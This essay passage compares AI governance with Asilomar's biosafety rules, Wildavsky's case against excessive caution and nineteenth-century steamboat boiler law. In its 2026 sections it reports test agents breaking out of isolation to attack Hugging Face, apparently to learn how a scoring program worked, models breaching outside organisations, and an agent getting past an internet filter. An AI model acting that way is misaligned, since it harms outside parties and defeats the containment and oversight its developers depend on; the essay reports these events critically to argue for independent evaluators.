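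The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg and four other organisers proposed matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments. Riskier ones needed special cabinets, or sealed rooms that let air in but not out. A few, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, had to wait. The scientists also wanted to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

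Leveson distinguishes between removing a hazard and guarding against it. Builders, for example, can use materials that do not burn, or they can install sprinklers and rely on them to work. Weakening the bacteria so that they die outside the laboratory removes the hazard, whereas a sealed room only guards against it and fails if someone carries bacteria out on a sleeve.

Nobody at Asilomar knew how large the risks were, so the levels were partly guesses. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded. Its scientists then tested one of the main fears in a maximum-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules as such results came in. The feared epidemics never happened, either because the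 rules worked or because the danger had always been small.

AI developers would find some of this hard to copy. Biologists could weaken a bacterium and still learn what they wanted about the DNA inside it, but a developer studying how a highly capable system behaves cannot weaken the system without changing the behavior. Many of the biologists also depended on public money, which made the rules easy to enforce, while the leading AI companies compete with private money. But developers could copy the order of events at Asilomar, where biologists paused before any accident and resumed under rules for everyone.

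### Wildavsky's warning

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that too much caution could be dangerous. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised what he called "trial without error", the principle that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He argued that people learn which things are dangerous and which make life safer by trying them, so a rule that forbids error also prevents learning and leaves people with the dangers they already have. In 1824, for instance, members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines in steamboats. A ban would have saved many lives, but engineers would have had fewer high-pressure boilers to learn from in working out how to make them safe.

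When people cannot predict which danger will strike, Wildavsky preferred that they rely on resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, rather than try to anticipate every harm. He accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. He also wanted many people to run many small trials, so that each error would stay small.

That last condition limits his argument. The argument works well for a new medicine or a new kind of boiler, but it gives little support to a trial that could end in a failure nobody can recover from. A defender of Wildavsky could answer that people can imagine such a failure for almost any new technology, and that if they forbade everything on those grounds they would never learn anything. This is a good reason to ask for a plausible mechanism and some evidence before forbidding a trial. For AI, there is at least some evidence that systems can get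 out of their test environments.

People can also produce errors to learn from without hurting anyone. Bache's team deliberately burst boilers in a quarry, away from river passengers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers. The test was supposed to isolate them, much as the quarry had kept the exploding boilers away from people. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked,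 not to steal the answers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days after that announcement, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

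These failures were recoverable, and both companies could learn from them. But the isolation meant to limit the damage failed, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack. A more capable system could do much more in a week. With 1,200 agents running at once, people also cannot learn from what one does before the next one acts.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

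The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and the pause still appeared to be in force in early October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably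 stay within the limits it was given.

These pauses show that companies can stop, even in the middle of a race. But they fall far short of Asilomar, because each came after something had gone wrong, applied to a single company, and left that company to decide when it had learned enough to go on. Within about a month of the end of OpenAI's August pause, another agent had got past its restrictions. Either the company had not learned enough in August or it had learned about a different problem, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

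### Who takes the risk

Steamboat passengers at least chose to go aboard. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a boiler safety bill, said he had never had an accident because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order, but most passengers could not have judged the answer.

Some passengers had little choice anyway. In April 1865, when the law of 1852 had been in force for twelve years, the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people aboard, though it was licensed for 376 passengers. Most were Union soldiers just released from prison camps and desperate to get home. The captain, who owned part of the boat, received $5 for each enlisted man. During the stop, workers had hurriedly patched a boiler with a plate thinner than the original. Thomson reports that the explosion and fire on the boat probably killed more than 1,500 people, including the captain.

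Victims of boiler explosions could sue, and the 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. But few sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay. Liability is a weak restraint on anyone who can do more damage than they could pay for, and a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue.

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, everyone alive is in the same position, including people in countries with no AI companies and no say over the laws that govern those companies. But no large technology has ever had the consent of everyone it affects. Requiring such consent would let any one person block a new medicine without the consent of the people it could have saved.

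The scientists at Asilomar had mostly made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a middle course in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council halted such work for several months and asked a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to study it. The board heard both sides and recommended allowing the experiments under stricter conditions than the national ones. The residents could not judge every technical detail, but they would have been among those at risk, and they did not stand to gain from the research.

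No city council could do this for a risk that crosses borders, but governments could still give the decision to people who do not work for the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see much of what their employees see. If the companies also choose and pay these evaluators and can ignore their findings, the evaluators will be in much the same position as the boiler inspectors of 1838, who were paid by the boiler owners. The inspectors who came after 1852 were paid by the government and could order an owner to make changes.
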